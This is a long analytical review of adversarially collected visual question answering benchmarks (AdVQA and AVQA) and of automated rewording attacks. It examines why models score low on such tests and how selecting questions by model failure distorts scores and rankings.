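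The comparison is slightly unfair to the models because the rule is given the type of each answer in advance, and the models' list of possible answers did not include "unanswerable". Giving that answer scores 8.8% on "other" questions, which adds about 3.6 points to the rule's overall score. This score also means that the validators approved some questions that the people assigned to answer them could not answer.

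The yes/no questions don't raise this problem, since every model can answer "no". Always answering "no" would have scored 65.9% on them, compared with 56.8% for VisualBERT and 50.4% for the retrained MoViE+MCAN. The models probably scored lower because they are biased toward "yes". A yes/no question fools a model only when the right answer is the opposite of the model's, so if MoViE+MCAN answers "yes" too often, most of the yes/no questions that fool it will have the answer "no". Other models with the same bias will then also do badly on them.

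BERT scored 67.3% on yes/no questions without seeing the images. It answered "no" to two thirds of them. When asked about a sign or a piece of writing, it mostly guessed "stop", and when asked what someone was holding, it guessed "tennis racket". Sheng and colleagues write that most of the models with access to the images could not beat BERT, but in their conference results, five of the ten scored below it and five above. None of the ten beat BERT by more than two points overall.

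People did better on AdVQA than on VQA v2 by the usual measure of agreement. At least three of the ten people gave the same answer to 97.8% of the validation questions, compared with 93.4% in VQA v2. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the writers asked more specific questions because they had to decide whether the model was definitely wrong. They also mention chance and differences in procedure as possible explanations. The validity check probably helped too, since it removed many questions with more than one reasonable answer. Even so, all ten people agreed on only 27.8% of the validation questions.

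### Why a second copy of the same model did better

The model in the loop had failed every question in AdVQA, but it still scored 13.9% because the VQA formula can give credit for an answer that the validators judged wrong. For example, when ten people answered a question about how many people are in a room, five answered 6, three answered 7, one answered 5 and one answered 8. The formula gives a model 0.9 for answering 7, even if the validators considered 7 wrong. When Sheng and colleagues ran the model again on the test questions on which all ten people agreed, it scored 0.18%.

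They also retrained MoViE+MCAN from a different random starting point. The new copy scored 30.0%, while the original had scored 13.9%. In the June version the scores were 26.6% and 10.3%, so the gap is about sixteen points in both versions.

Sheng and colleagues offer two explanations. The writers may have learned the weaknesses of one particular copy of the model and written some questions that fool it because of chance details of its training. Or the new copy may have benefited from how the researchers selected it. Researchers usually save several snapshots of a model during training and keep the one that does best on a validation set. Sheng and colleagues used the AdVQA validation questions to choose snapshots of the models they tested afterwards, but they could not have done this for the model in the loop, because those questions did not exist yet.

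Selection may explain part of the gap, since the new copy scored 3.8 points lower than the original on VQA v2, as one would expect if the choice of snapshot favoured AdVQA at the expense of ordinary questions. But sixteen points is a lot to gain from choosing a snapshot. When Sheng and colleagues trained VisualBERT further on the AdVQA validation questions, its test score rose by 7.5 points, from 32.0% to 39.5%, and ViLBERT's rose by 6.1. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from errors peculiar to the original copy.

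Nie and colleagues had rotated several models to prevent this, but the AdVQA writers faced a single copy throughout.

The new copy still scored 40 points lower on AdVQA than on VQA v2, and models with other designs did about as badly. Sheng and colleagues therefore argue that the questions mostly reveal shortcomings of VQA methods in general.

### What the questions were about

Nobody told the question writers which weakness to look for, so the mix of questions in AdVQA hints at where models fail. The first three rows of this table compare the test sets, and the other two cover only AdVQA.

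| | VQA v2 | AdVQA, June 2021 | AdVQA, conference version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | 38.4% | 17.9% | 23.2% |
| Number questions | 12.3% | 41.9% | 35.7% |
| Other questions | 49.3% | 40.2% | 41.1% |
| Validation questions answerable with text found in the image | – | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| Answers that never occur in VQA v2's training data | – | 50.9% | 52.6% |

The share of number questions roughly tripled, although MoViE+MCAN had a module for counting. In the conference version, 27.9% of the validation questions begin with "how many". People asked about fingers, ears, pillows and chairs. Of the fifteen most frequent questions, nine are about counting and three are about the time.

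The increase has two possible sources, because a type of question becomes common in AdVQA if the model often gets it wrong or if writers often ask it. Nguyen and colleagues report that a single MCAN model with their module scored 88.39% on yes/no questions in VQA v2, 57.05% on number questions and 63.28% on the rest. Given the mix of questions in VQA v2, number questions account for roughly 19% of the credit the model lost. A collection of its ordinary errors would therefore contain about 19% number questions, and AdVQA has almost twice that. Writers must have asked for counts more often than the VQA v2 workers did, or asked for harder ones. They may well have noticed that counting questions fooled the model and kept using them. The types of the questions that the model answered correctly would settle this, but Sheng and colleagues do not report them.

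Sheng and colleagues also sorted 50 validation questions by hand according to what it takes to answer them, with some questions in several groups. Seventeen involved the position of something, sixteen reading and ten recognising colours. Five required outside knowledge, five required recognising uncommon objects and only one required counting. A random sample of 50 should contain about fourteen "how many" questions if they make up 27.9% of the set. Either the sample was not random or the researchers defined counting more narrowly, so the other figures from this sample deserve caution too.

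Sheng and colleagues also estimated automatically how many questions involve reading. They ran Rosetta on the validation photographs and checked whether the words it found matched the answer, allowing for one wrong character. The words matched for 11.1% of the questions. The true share is probably higher, since Rosetta misses some text and the answer may only be implied by what is written.

About half of AdVQA's distinct answers never occur in VQA v2's training data, and 75.4% occur only once in the AdVQA validation set. These rare answers belong to relatively few questions, so most questions were still possible for models that choose from a fixed list. A standard list of VQA v2 answers covers 87.2% of the validation questions. Those it can't cover include one about three letters that spell "pub" and one about a boat with "Sanssouci" written on its side.

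The questions were also longer, averaging 8.1 words compared with 6.3 in VQA v2. Writers often had to say which person or object they meant.

### Which explanations the evidence supports

Sheng and colleagues attribute the low scores to six causes, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others. They say that models cannot read text, cannot count, fit the questions and answers of VQA v2 too closely, lack outside knowledge, do not recognize rare concepts, and have a weak understanding of images and language together.

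Counting is the weakness with the best evidence. The question writers found many counting errors in a model built to count, and a retrained copy of that model scored 34.5% on number questions, below the 35.6% it would have scored by always answering "2". *Towards Automated Error Analysis* (2022) used a program to find patterns in ViLBERT's mistakes on ordinary VQA questions, which were not written to fool a model, and one pattern was miscounting in cluttered scenes.

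In that analysis, the largest group of mistakes involved reading text, including signs, dates and web addresses. The patterns covered only 14.1% of ViLBERT's errors, so they explain little about the rest. Still, they are consistent with the AdVQA questions about clocks and signs, and models without any means of recognising text would be expected to fail to read it. Li, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial VQA*, also found that models made more mistakes on counting, reading, common sense and relations between objects.

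Sheng and colleagues cite M4C's first place as further evidence that reading matters. The June version of the paper supported this argument better than the conference version does. In June, M4C beat VisualBERT by five points on "other" questions, which include most questions about the text on a sign or label. In the conference version, it led by only 0.4 points on those and by one point on number questions. Its clear advantage was on yes/no questions (64.7% to 56.8%), where reading should seldom matter. However, M4C used the same list of answers as the other models, which may have limited how much reading could help it.

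The June version also reports that the largest VinVL model scored 37.1% on the validation questions, compared with 33.3% for M4C. VinVL could not read text, but it had a better component for recognising objects. The result suggests that better vision might have helped as much as reading, although the scores aren't strictly comparable, because Sheng and colleagues did not train VinVL themselves and its training data overlapped with the validation photographs.

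There is moderate evidence that the models were fitted too closely to VQA v2. VisualBERT and ViLBERT improved by six to eight points after training on the AdVQA validation questions, so part of their trouble was that the questions and answers were unfamiliar. Some of that improvement may be superficial, since VisualBERT would have gained about two points just by learning to answer "no" to every yes/no question. Both models still failed most of the test after the extra training.

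Sheng and colleagues show that AdVQA has many unusual answers, but they don't show that rare concepts caused the failures. Comparing scores for rare and common answers would have tested this, as it did in GQA-OOD. The claim that models lack outside knowledge is a conjecture based on the five questions in the hand-sorted sample. Weak understanding of images and language together is too broad an explanation to test with these results. It fits the finding that models with access to the image hardly beat BERT, but so would almost any other weakness in using the image.

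Sheng and colleagues also name four unlikely causes of the low scores. Their strongest case is against the list of answers, which covers 87.2% of the questions and so can't explain scores near 30%. They also doubt that the models were poor at processing language, because BERT, which handles language well, did no better. But BERT never saw the pictures, so its score is weak evidence of how much better language processing would help a model that sees them.

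As evidence that a lack of pretraining doesn't explain the low scores, the AdVQA paper cites UniT, which did as well as the other models although its image and language components were first trained separately, not on captioned photographs. UniT differs from those models in other ways too, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Comparing VILLA with UNITER comes closer, because VILLA is UNITER with additional training on computed perturbations. On the AdVQA test, the smaller versions of the two models scored 27.55% and 27.56%, and the larger VILLA scored about one point lower than the larger UNITER.

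## Three rounds of attack and retraining

On 1 June 2021, Li and colleagues posted another large collection of questions that had fooled VQA models, called Adversarial VQA, or AVQA. It is easily confused with AdVQA, which Sheng and colleagues posted the same month. AdVQA's question writers tried to fool a single copy of one model throughout, whereas Li's team had people question three models and retrained the models between rounds, as in Adversarial NLI. AVQA can therefore help show whether a VQA model gets harder to fool after training on questions that fooled it, which AdVQA could not.

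### How a round worked

A Mechanical Turk worker typed a question about an image, and a model answered immediately. The worker then marked the answer "definitely correct", "definitely wrong" or "not sure". Only "definitely wrong" counted as fooling the model, so doubtful cases did not enter the tests. If the worker chose that verdict, they had to give the right answer. Otherwise, they tried again, up to five times per image. Three workers questioned the model about each image.

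For each question, the system randomly picked LXMERT, UNITER base or UNITER large. LXMERT processes the image and the question separately before combining them, while UNITER processes them together from the start. Choosing a model at random was meant to stop writers from exploiting the quirks of a single model, which had probably happened with AdVQA. This protection was incomplete because all three models are transformers, neural networks built around attention, and receive the image as a set of regions picked out by an object detector. Li and colleagues acknowledged this limit and planned to add other kinds of model later.

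Nine other people then answered each question that had apparently fooled the model and said how confident they were. They saw the image and the question but not the model's answer. If more than three of them gave the same answer as the model, the researchers overruled the writer and no longer counted the model's answer as an error. They also dropped questions on which no two of the nine agreed. With the writer's answer included, each remaining question had ten answers, so the researchers could use the usual VQA scoring formula.

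Li's team let the writers ask any type of question, as long as it was objective, concerned the image and had an exact answer, so that the team's own ideas about what is hard would not shape the test. During collection, the team also removed each writer's repetitive questions so that nobody could succeed just by reusing a template.

After each round, the researchers retrained the models on the new questions, including those the models had answered correctly. They held back some of the confirmed errors for validation and test sets.

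Most earlier robustness tests used COCO photographs that the models had already seen in training, so AVQA used pictures from other sources. The first two rounds used Conceptual Captions, a collection of captioned images from the web. The third round added film stills from the VCR dataset and images from Fakeddit, a dataset of pictures posted by internet users, which made it possible to check whether the models also failed on other kinds of pictures.

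### Why the models did not become harder to fool

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 13,700 | 13,100 | 11,100 |
| Questions submitted | 93,100 | 70,400 | 79,500 |
| Writer claimed an error | 48.9% | 56.1% | 50.7% |
| Validated error rate | 35.2% | 49.0% | 34.4% |
| Average tries | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Average seconds per confirmed error | 71 | 54 | 57 |

In Adversarial NLI, the model's validated error rate more than halved after the first round, and writers needed more tries to fool it. Nothing similar happened with AVQA, where the average number of tries stayed at about 1.6 and the median was 1 in every round. These figures seem to cover only successful attempts, so the average would be somewhat higher if it included images that writers gave up on.

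The published rate of 49.0% for the second round is probably too high. Li and colleagues describe a split of 60% for training, 10% for validation and 30% for testing, so the validation and test sets, which contain only confirmed errors, should together hold about 40% of them. In the first round, these two sets have 13,300 questions, which implies about 33,000 confirmed errors, or 36% of the questions submitted. The same calculation gives 34% for the third round, and both results are within a point of the published rates. For the second round, it gives 39%.

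Even a rise from 35% to 39% needs explaining, since the models had by then trained on the first round's questions. Li's team suggest that the writers got better at finding weaknesses, or that the models learned little from the new data.

There is some evidence that the writers improved. They needed about 17 seconds less per confirmed error in the second round than in the first, and they asked more questions of the kinds that had worked before, such as counting. Practice would explain this only if many of the same people came back for the later rounds.

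The evidence that the models learned little is stronger. After training on the first round's questions, UNITER-base went from 17.9% to 22.9% on other questions from that round, LXMERT from 18.2% to 22.7% and UNITER-large from 23.7% to 26.6%. Nie and colleagues report a larger gain in Adversarial NLI, where adding the first round's data raised RoBERTa's score on that round's test from 54.0% to 68.7%, although the writers in that round had been trying to fool a different model.

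Both explanations assume that the images in the first two rounds were equally difficult, and they probably weren't. Li's team mention that the second round had more images that were abstract or contained text. Harder images could have raised the error rate even if the writers and models had stayed the same.

The images may also explain the drop in the third round. Film stills mostly show people, as many COCO photographs do, so they were more familiar to the models. Before any training on AVQA, UNITER-base scored 23.3% on the third round's questions about film stills and 19.6% on those about Fakeddit images. Nie and colleagues gave a separate error rate for Wikipedia passages, but Li's team give none for the Conceptual Captions images in their third round.

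Separating the explanations properly would require the same writers to question the old and the retrained models about the same images. The models clearly gained little from retraining, and much of the variation between rounds could come from differences between the images.

### What training on all three rounds achieved

The table shows accuracy in percent on the test questions from all three rounds, before and after training on AVQA. The models had already trained on VQA v2 and Visual Genome, another collection of questions about photographs.

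| Model | VQA v2 | AVQA, before | AVQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD | 67.6 | 19.7 | 22.8 |
| ClipBERT | 69.1 | 21.2 | 24.4 |
| LXMERT (in the loop) | 72.3 | 19.3 | 24.1 |
| UNITER-base (in the loop) | 72.7 | 18.8 | 24.1 |
| UNITER-large (in the loop) | 73.8 | 20.6 | 24.8 |
| VILLA-base | 73.4 | 19.7 | 26.1 |
| VILLA-large | 74.6 | 20.4 | 25.3 |

UNITER-large scored 73.8% on the ordinary questions in VQA v2 but only 20.6% on AVQA. Training on all three rounds raised its AVQA score to just 24.8% and its VQA v2 score slightly, to 74.2%.

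BUTD and ClipBERT, which were not used to collect the questions, scored about as badly on them as the models that were. BUTD predates large-scale training on captioned images, and ClipBERT works directly from the image instead of from detected regions. The models' scores differ by seven points on VQA v2 but by less than two and a half on AVQA. ClipBERT, one of the weakest on VQA v2, had the highest AVQA score before retraining.

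People agreed less on AVQA than on AdVQA, with human scores of 78.2% and 89.0%, probably partly because a question could stay in AVQA even if only two of the nine people agreed on an answer. About 12% of the questions also have answers missing from the standard VQA v2 list. Li and colleagues calculate that a perfect model limited to that list would score 79.3%. Neither problem is nearly large enough to explain the models' scores of around 20%.

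Adding questions that the models had answered correctly did not help much. Most of these questions also went into the training data, nearly doubling its size. For UNITER-base, including them raised the score on the first round's validation questions from 25.6% to 26.9%, made no difference on the second round's and added less than a point on the third's. Training UNITER-base on AVQA alone, without the older data, did not help either. It still scored only about 25% on each round's test, and its VQA v2 score fell to 60.0%.

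VILLA has extra training on computed perturbations. Its base version gained the most from AVQA, but its large version finished only half a point ahead of UNITER-large. Li's team point out that such perturbations don't change which objects or question types occur in the training data. The perturbations are unlikely to teach a model to count or to recognise a half-hidden object.

A model's score can depend heavily on which model the writers were questioning. UNITER-base scored 20.2% on the third round's test before any training on AVQA, and 18.7% after training on the first two rounds. This drop does not necessarily mean that the model became worse. The retrained version was one of the three models that the writers questioned in the third round, so the test contains many of its errors.

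Li's team also checked whether training on AVQA helps with other robustness tests. They trained UNITER-base on VQA v2, with and without AVQA, and tested both versions on several of the pre-2021 tests that used rule-built or reworded questions.

| Test | VQA v2 only | With AVQA |
|---|---|---|
| VQA-Rephrasings, accuracy | 64.56% | 65.42% |
| VQA-LOL, first set, accuracy | 54.54% | 55.10% |
| VQA-LOL, second set, accuracy | 50.00% | 51.36% |
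| VQA-Introspect, main question and sub-question both right | 56.80% | 57.93% |
| IV-VQA, answer changed after an irrelevant object went (lower is better) | 8.44% | 8.43% |
| CV-VQA, count did not fall by one (lower is better) | 39.97% | 38.40% |

(The paper prints the last two labels the other way round, but the rates near 40% belong to the counting test.)

Every score improved slightly. The second VQA-LOL score is still close to what guessing would give on yes/no questions. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Vision-and-Language Pre-trained Models* (2020), an earlier study by three of the same four researchers, reported gains of 10 to 13 points over the previous best results on the first four of these tests. That study compared newer, pretrained models with older ones, so it had more room for improvement. Still, it suggests that a better model helped far more than adding AVQA did.

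It is also unclear whether the small gains came from the adversarial questions or simply from having more questions. A control model trained on the same number of extra ordinary questions would have settled this. Training on questions that no person wrote to fool a model can also raise scores. In *Q* (2023), researchers had a model write questions about unlabelled images and then trained on them. This raised the VQA-Rephrasings score by 2.1 points and the AdVQA score by 6, though with a different model and different starting data.

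### How a model without images scored almost as well

Li's team also replaced UNITER-base's image data with zeros, so that the model had to answer from the question alone. The table compares this version with the ordinary one.

| UNITER-base | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AVQA, with images | 17.9 | 18.6 | 20.2 | 72.7 |
| Before AVQA, question only | 17.8 | 17.0 | 21.3 | 45.8 |
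| After AVQA, with images | 24.9 | 23.9 | 23.3 | 72.7 |
| After AVQA, question only | 19.8 | 20.8 | 22.8 | 46.2 |

Before the model was trained on AVQA, seeing the image raised its score by 27 points on VQA v2 but by almost nothing on AVQA. In the third round, the model scored slightly higher without the image.

This result follows largely from how the questions were chosen, so it doesn't show that UNITER ignores images in general, or that people could answer AVQA questions without looking. Suppose a model with images correctly answers 73 of 100 ordinary questions, and the same model without images answers 46. If we keep only the 27 questions that the model with images got wrong, we remove every question on which seeing the image led to a right answer. The model with images then scores zero, while the one without may still get a few right by guessing a common answer. The effect is weaker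 in AVQA because each question had to fool only one of three models.

*Vision-Language Pre-training*, a 2022 survey that some of the AVQA researchers helped write, describes such datasets as valuable for exposing models' weaknesses but warns readers not to underestimate the models, since the questions were collected specifically to fool them.

After training, the full model improved by 7.0, 5.4 and 3.1 points in the three rounds, and the question-only model improved by 1.9, 3.7 and 1.5. So between about a quarter and two thirds of the full model's gain could have come from learning which answers are common in AVQA. For example, Li's team suggest that AVQA has more counting questions whose answer is not "2", the most common count in VQA v2. A model can learn to answer "2" less often without getting better at counting. In the third round, the fully trained model was only half a point better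 with images than without.

To test whether unfamiliar answer frequencies caused the low scores, the researchers tried a training method by Teney and colleagues that had done well on VQA-CP. It pairs a question with a random image and discourages the model from giving the original answer, which would usually be wrong for the new image. With BUTD, the method raised the VQA-CP score from 40.6% to 44.0%, but the AVQA score barely changed, from 23.9% to 23.8%. With UNITER-base, it lowered the AVQA score slightly. These results are weak evidence against answer frequencies as the cause, because methods that help on VQA-CP had already failed to help on rare answers in GQA-OOD.

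### What people asked

Researchers sorted 300 randomly chosen questions from each round into categories by hand, and a question could belong to several. For example, "What company is on the back of the referee?" involves reading text, knowing what a referee is, and working out which words belong to which person.

| Category | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 23.3% | 30.0% | 35.3% |
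| Reading text | 10.7% | 22.7% | 13.0% |
| Position | 14.7% | 12.0% | 13.0% |
| Relations between objects | 8.3% | 27.7% | 28.3% |
| Common sense | 17.3% | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| Other reasoning, such as comparison | 0.7% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Colour, shape and texture | 9.7% | 12.7% | 11.7% |
| Actions | 4.3% | 9.3% | 4.3% |
| Small objects | 13.3% | 22.7% | 20.0% |
| Partly hidden objects | 14.7% | 10.0% | 20.0% |
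| Abstract objects, such as those in paintings | 6.3% | 15.3% | 6.0% |

The rise in counting also appears in the full set of confirmed errors, where number questions made up 23.4%, 29.9% and 35.6% in the three rounds, almost exactly the shares in the hand-sorted sample. Li and colleagues report that the counting questions also became harder. In the first round, most were about normal-sized objects in plain view, while later ones were often about small or partly hidden objects.

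The other increases are harder to judge because the average question also received more labels. The first-round percentages add up to 123%, or about 1.2 labels per question, compared with 1.9 in the second round and 1.8 in the third. Questions may have become more complicated, as Li's team think, since writers increasingly identified objects by their position and their relation to other things. But the people sorting the questions may also have begun to apply labels more readily, which would raise several categories at once. Either change could explain the jump in questions about relations from 8% to 28%.

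Questions that involved reading or abstract objects were most common in the second round and became less common in the third. Li's team attribute the peak to the second round's images, which more often contained writing or abstract scenes.

The mix of errors in the table depends on what people chose to ask, as it did with AdVQA, so it cannot show that models make more mistakes on counting, reading, relations and common sense, as Li's team conclude. If people ask 40 counting questions and the model gets 20 wrong, and they ask 10 questions about clocks and it gets 9 wrong, counting accounts for more than twice as many errors, although the model is much worse at clocks. AVQA's training data includes many of the questions that the models answered correctly, so someone could still sort them by type and estimate the failure rate for each.

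The categories show that people found varied weaknesses. Successful questions included "Is the egg yolk cooked?" and "How many natural satellites are in the sky?", and none of the earlier single-rule tests would have produced both.

### Whether a program could have done the same

Programs can also look for questions that fool a model, usually by rewording existing ones. Li's team tried three such methods on questions about 5,000 COCO images and compared the results with those of the AVQA writers.

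| Method | Success rate | Average tries | Fall in the model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVQA writers | 38.1% | 1.6 | – |
| Sears | 11.6% | 3.0 | 6.1 points |
| Textfooler | 1.4% | 39.5 | 1.3 points |
| Sememe+PSO | 88.6% | 35.9 | 72.4 points |

*Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced Sears. The method paraphrases a sentence by translating it into other languages and back, then looks for simple rules behind the paraphrases that change a model's answer. On an earlier VQA model, replacing "What" with "Which" in questions such as "What color is the jet?" turned 3.9% of the correct answers into wrong ones, and changing "color" to "colour" did so for 2.2%.

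Textfooler, introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), replaces individual words. It first deletes each word in turn to see which ones matter most to the model's answer. Starting with the most important, it tries up to 50 near-synonyms of the same part of speech and accepts only those that, according to another program, keep the sentence's meaning similar. On film reviews, this cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. On VQA questions it hardly worked. Questions are short and so offer few words to replace, but that can't fully explain the failure, because Textfooler also succeeded on sentence pairs from a language inference test whose texts average eight words.

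Sememe+PSO replaces words with others that have the same sememes, the smallest units of meaning in a language. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) takes the sememes from HowNet, a database that describes over 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 sememes. A search procedure called particle swarm optimisation then tries out combinations of replacements. The 88.6% success rate is misleading because the method attacked only questions longer than ten words and skipped 94.8% of the questions, so it fooled the model on fewer than 5% of all questions.

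Even these successes may not be real errors. A program might treat "window" and "skylight" as near-synonyms, which may be fine in a sentence without a picture. But if a photograph shows a house with six windows and no skylights, changing the word changes the correct count. The model may then give a different answer because the question is different, so someone has to look at the image again to tell whether the model made an error. Li's team found many reworded questions with this problem.

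The comparison favours people partly because the AVQA writers could ask anything they liked, while the programs had to preserve the meaning of an existing question. Ribeiro and colleagues had made a fairer comparison, using 100 questions that a VQA model answered correctly. They asked three workers to reword each question, with ten attempts and immediate feedback, and other people judged whether the meaning had stayed the same. The workers succeeded in 101 of the 300 cases and the program in 108. When workers instead chose from the program's five best rewordings, they succeeded in 135. People are apparently no better than programs at fooling a model by rewording alone, so the AVQA writers' advantage probably came from their freedom to ask new questions.

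Rewording errors are also much easier to fix. Ribeiro and colleagues applied four of their rewording rules to the training questions and retrained the model. Its error rate on reworded versions of questions it had answered correctly fell from 12.6% to 1.4%. The new training questions had the same form as the test questions, whereas AVQA's writers could switch to a different object, count or sign.

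By 2026, programs could write new questions as well. *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) describes a loop in which a large teacher model replaces the human writer. Given an image and a list of a smaller student model's known weaknesses, the teacher writes questions that target those weaknesses and grades the student's answers. After each round, it updates the list using the 40 most recent failures. This can continue for hundreds of rounds, far more than would be practical with paid writers. But because the teacher also grades the answers, it may count a correct answer as a failure if it misreads the image. AVQA had nine other people to catch such mistakes.

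## What a score means when questions were kept because a model failed

UNITER scored 44 points lower on AdVQA than on VQA v2. Part of that drop comes from how the questions were chosen. AdVQA contains only questions that MoViE+MCAN had failed, and choosing questions this way lowers the scores of that model and of models like it more than the scores of others. This distortion is the selection effect. It complicates the case for collecting failures, which runs roughly as follows:

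1. Models match people on fixed tests but still fail simple questions, so the fixed tests miss real weaknesses.
2. Fixed tests miss them because they repeat easy cases, contain patterns that a model can exploit, and stay the same while researchers tune their models to them.
3. A person who questions a working model can find weaknesses that nobody had listed.
4. If other people confirm that the model was wrong, the fault lies with the model and not with the question.
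5. A model that answers more of these questions correctly is therefore a better model.
6. Training on these questions makes a model better at the task in general.

Critics largely agree that fixed tests can become too easy for models. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, report that the makers of SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, had to reject most of the tasks that researchers proposed in 2019 because one existing model already did as well on them as a majority vote of crowdworkers. The dispute is mainly about how to interpret scores on questions written to fool models, and whether those questions make good training data.

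### Three equally good models, three different scores

Suppose writers ask a model 1,000 questions at three levels of difficulty. Suppose also that a retrained copy of the model has the same chance of answering each question correctly, but that whether it succeeds is independent of whether the original did.

| Questions | Chance of a right answer | Expected right answers | Expected failures | Failures that the copy gets right |
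|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 hard | 0.10 | 20 | 180 | 18 |
| 300 middling | 0.50 | 150 | 150 | 75 |
| 500 easy | 0.95 | 475 | 25 | 23.75 |
| 1,000 in all | – | 645 | 355 | 116.75 |

The model's expected accuracy is 64.5%. If the researchers keep only the 355 failures as a test, the model in the loop scores 0% on it. The copy has the same expected accuracy, but it scores 116.75 / 355, or about 33%. A third model also answers 64.5% of the original questions correctly. Because its weaknesses are unrelated to the first model's, the 355 questions are no harder for it than the rest, and it scores 64.5% on the test.

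The ranking of models can change too. A model with unrelated weaknesses that correctly answers only half of the original questions would score 50% on the test and appear to beat a copy of the model used to select the test questions.

The copy's expected score is

m − V / (1 − m)

where m is the average chance of a right answer and V is the variance of those chances across questions. Here it is 0.645 − 0.112 / 0.355 = 0.329. If all the questions were equally hard, V would be zero and the copy would score 64.5%. The gap between 0% and 33% therefore comes from failures that were partly bad luck, and the gap between 33% and 64.5% comes from real weaknesses, which the test contains in concentrated form.

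AdVQA shows the same pattern. In its first version, the original MoViE+MCAN scored 10.3% and the retrained copy 26.6%. Neither figure measures how often the model can answer people who are trying to fool it. The validated error rate of 37.7% is a better guide, and implies that the model got around 60% right, or more if the published total omits some attempts. The model had scored about 74% on VQA v2. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because people judged the answers to the adversarial questions while a formula marked those on VQA v2, but a fall from 74% to 60% is much smaller than a fall to 10%.

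The selection effect can't explain all of AdVQA's results, though. A model whose weaknesses were unrelated to MoViE+MCAN's would have scored far above the retrained copy, but none of the models that Sheng and colleagues tested on the first version scored above 34%. They must have shared many of MoViE+MCAN's weaknesses, perhaps including a bias towards answering "yes". These models' scores are much better evidence than the score of the model in the loop that the questions expose problems in VQA methods generally.

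### Whether the better model still comes out ahead

Low scores would matter less if they still ranked the models correctly. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested whether they do, using 18 language models. Hiring writers to fool each model would have been expensive, so they filtered four existing tests instead, two of natural language inference and two of common sense with multiple-choice questions.

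To filter a test with a given model, the researchers briefly trained the model on the task and took its internal representation of every question. They trained 64 simple classifiers on these representations, each using a different random part of the training data. They removed the test questions that at least three quarters of the classifiers got right, and repeated the process until few questions met that threshold. They then tested fully trained versions of all 18 models on the remaining questions.

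Stronger filtering models generally made the tests harder for every model. On MNLI, one of the inference tests, most models had scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

The models' ranking also changed with the filter. On the inference tests, the strongest filters left all the models' scores so close together that a few questions could move a model several places. On the common-sense tests, where scores stayed well above guessing, stronger models still tended to do better, but the exact order varied. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtered tests may be unreliable for comparing models, or that the ranking becomes noisy because more of the remaining questions are too hard for every model.

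They also found that models related to the filter were penalized. Researchers usually build a language model by taking a base model, already trained on large amounts of text, and training it further for a particular task. When the filter and the tested model shared a base, the tested model fell several places in the ranking, even though the two had been trained for the task separately. None of the 18 models rose, and only the weakest, which had little or no room to fall, avoided the penalty.

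Filtering a fixed stock of questions differs from collecting new ones, because a writer who sees a model fail can ask more questions of the same kind. Phang and colleagues therefore also looked at Adversarial NLI. In its second and third rounds, most models scored about as well as guessing, but RoBERTa-large, the type of model the writers had been trying to fool, scored well below that. This fits the other results, although few of the 18 models had been used to collect questions. The researchers advise testing many different models and not judging a test's difficulty by the model that helped to make it.

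Some newer tests use a panel of models instead of one. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a multiple-choice exam called MMLU, dropped questions that more than half of a panel of eight models had answered correctly. In November 2026, Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, worked out what such a rule does to the members of the panel. (This is Justin Li, who was not involved in AVQA.)

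Suppose that a panel of four keeps a question if fewer than two members answer it correctly. Model A's vote matters only when exactly one of the other three is right. If A is then wrong, the question stays, and if A is right, the question goes. Either way, A's vote works against A. If an outside model takes A's seat, A's score changes by

(e × s + l × (1 − s)) / n

Here s is A's score on the questions kept when the outsider votes, e is the number of questions kept only when A votes, l is the number kept only when the outsider votes, and n is the total kept when A votes. Since s lies between 0 and 1, the change can't be negative.

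For example, suppose the panel with the outsider keeps 100 questions and A answers 40 of them correctly. With A voting, five questions that A can answer are replaced by five that it can't. A then gets 35 of the 100 right, so its own vote has lowered its score by five points. AdVQA was the extreme case, with only one model on the panel.

The proof establishes only the direction of the penalty, so Li measured its size by drawing random panels from stored results. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, panel members lost an average of 4.07 points with eight models on the panel and 0.39 with 96. On MMLU, they lost 6.48 points with eight models and 1.03 with 64.

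When an eight-model panel voted on one wording of the programming tasks and Li scored its members on their answers to another wording, which had not counted in the vote, they still lost 1.24 points. Models outside the panel also lost points if half of its eight members came from their family. They scored 0.66 points lower than with a more mixed panel, relative to comparable models from other families.

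Li also compared how 75 models ranked on the full MMLU and on the MMLU questions kept in MMLU-Pro. Of the 2,775 pairs of models, 261 changed order, compared with 16 to 39 when the same number of questions was selected at random. Most of the changes involved models that scored close to chance. Among the 35 models that scored at least 30% on the kept questions, only seven of 595 pairs changed order, which is no more than random selection produces.

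When Li added models derived from panel members, 36 changes in the models' order were too large to be explained by chance. In all 36, the model that fell behind was descended from Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b, whose family had held four of the panel's eight votes. The filter may not be the only cause, because MMLU-Pro's makers also reviewed the questions afterwards, and the released data don't show which step removed a question. Li recommends that makers of such tests name the panel and its members' families, and that anyone comparing models report models from those families separately.

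Neither study used images, but the warning about scores close to guessing also applies to the VQA collections. On AdVQA, most models scored about as well as a rule that ignores the picture, so a difference of two or three points between two models is weak evidence that one is better.

### What a test made of failures leaves out

Bowman and Dahl's main objection is that a test that keeps only failures can leave out skills the task requires, because the model used to select the questions already has them. In the worked example, easy questions make up half of what people asked but only 7% of the test.

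Suppose a new model performs exactly as the old one did on the hard and middling questions but gets every easy question wrong. Its accuracy on the original 1,000 questions drops from 64.5% to 17%. It scores 26% on the test, only seven points below the retrained copy and far above the model in the loop.

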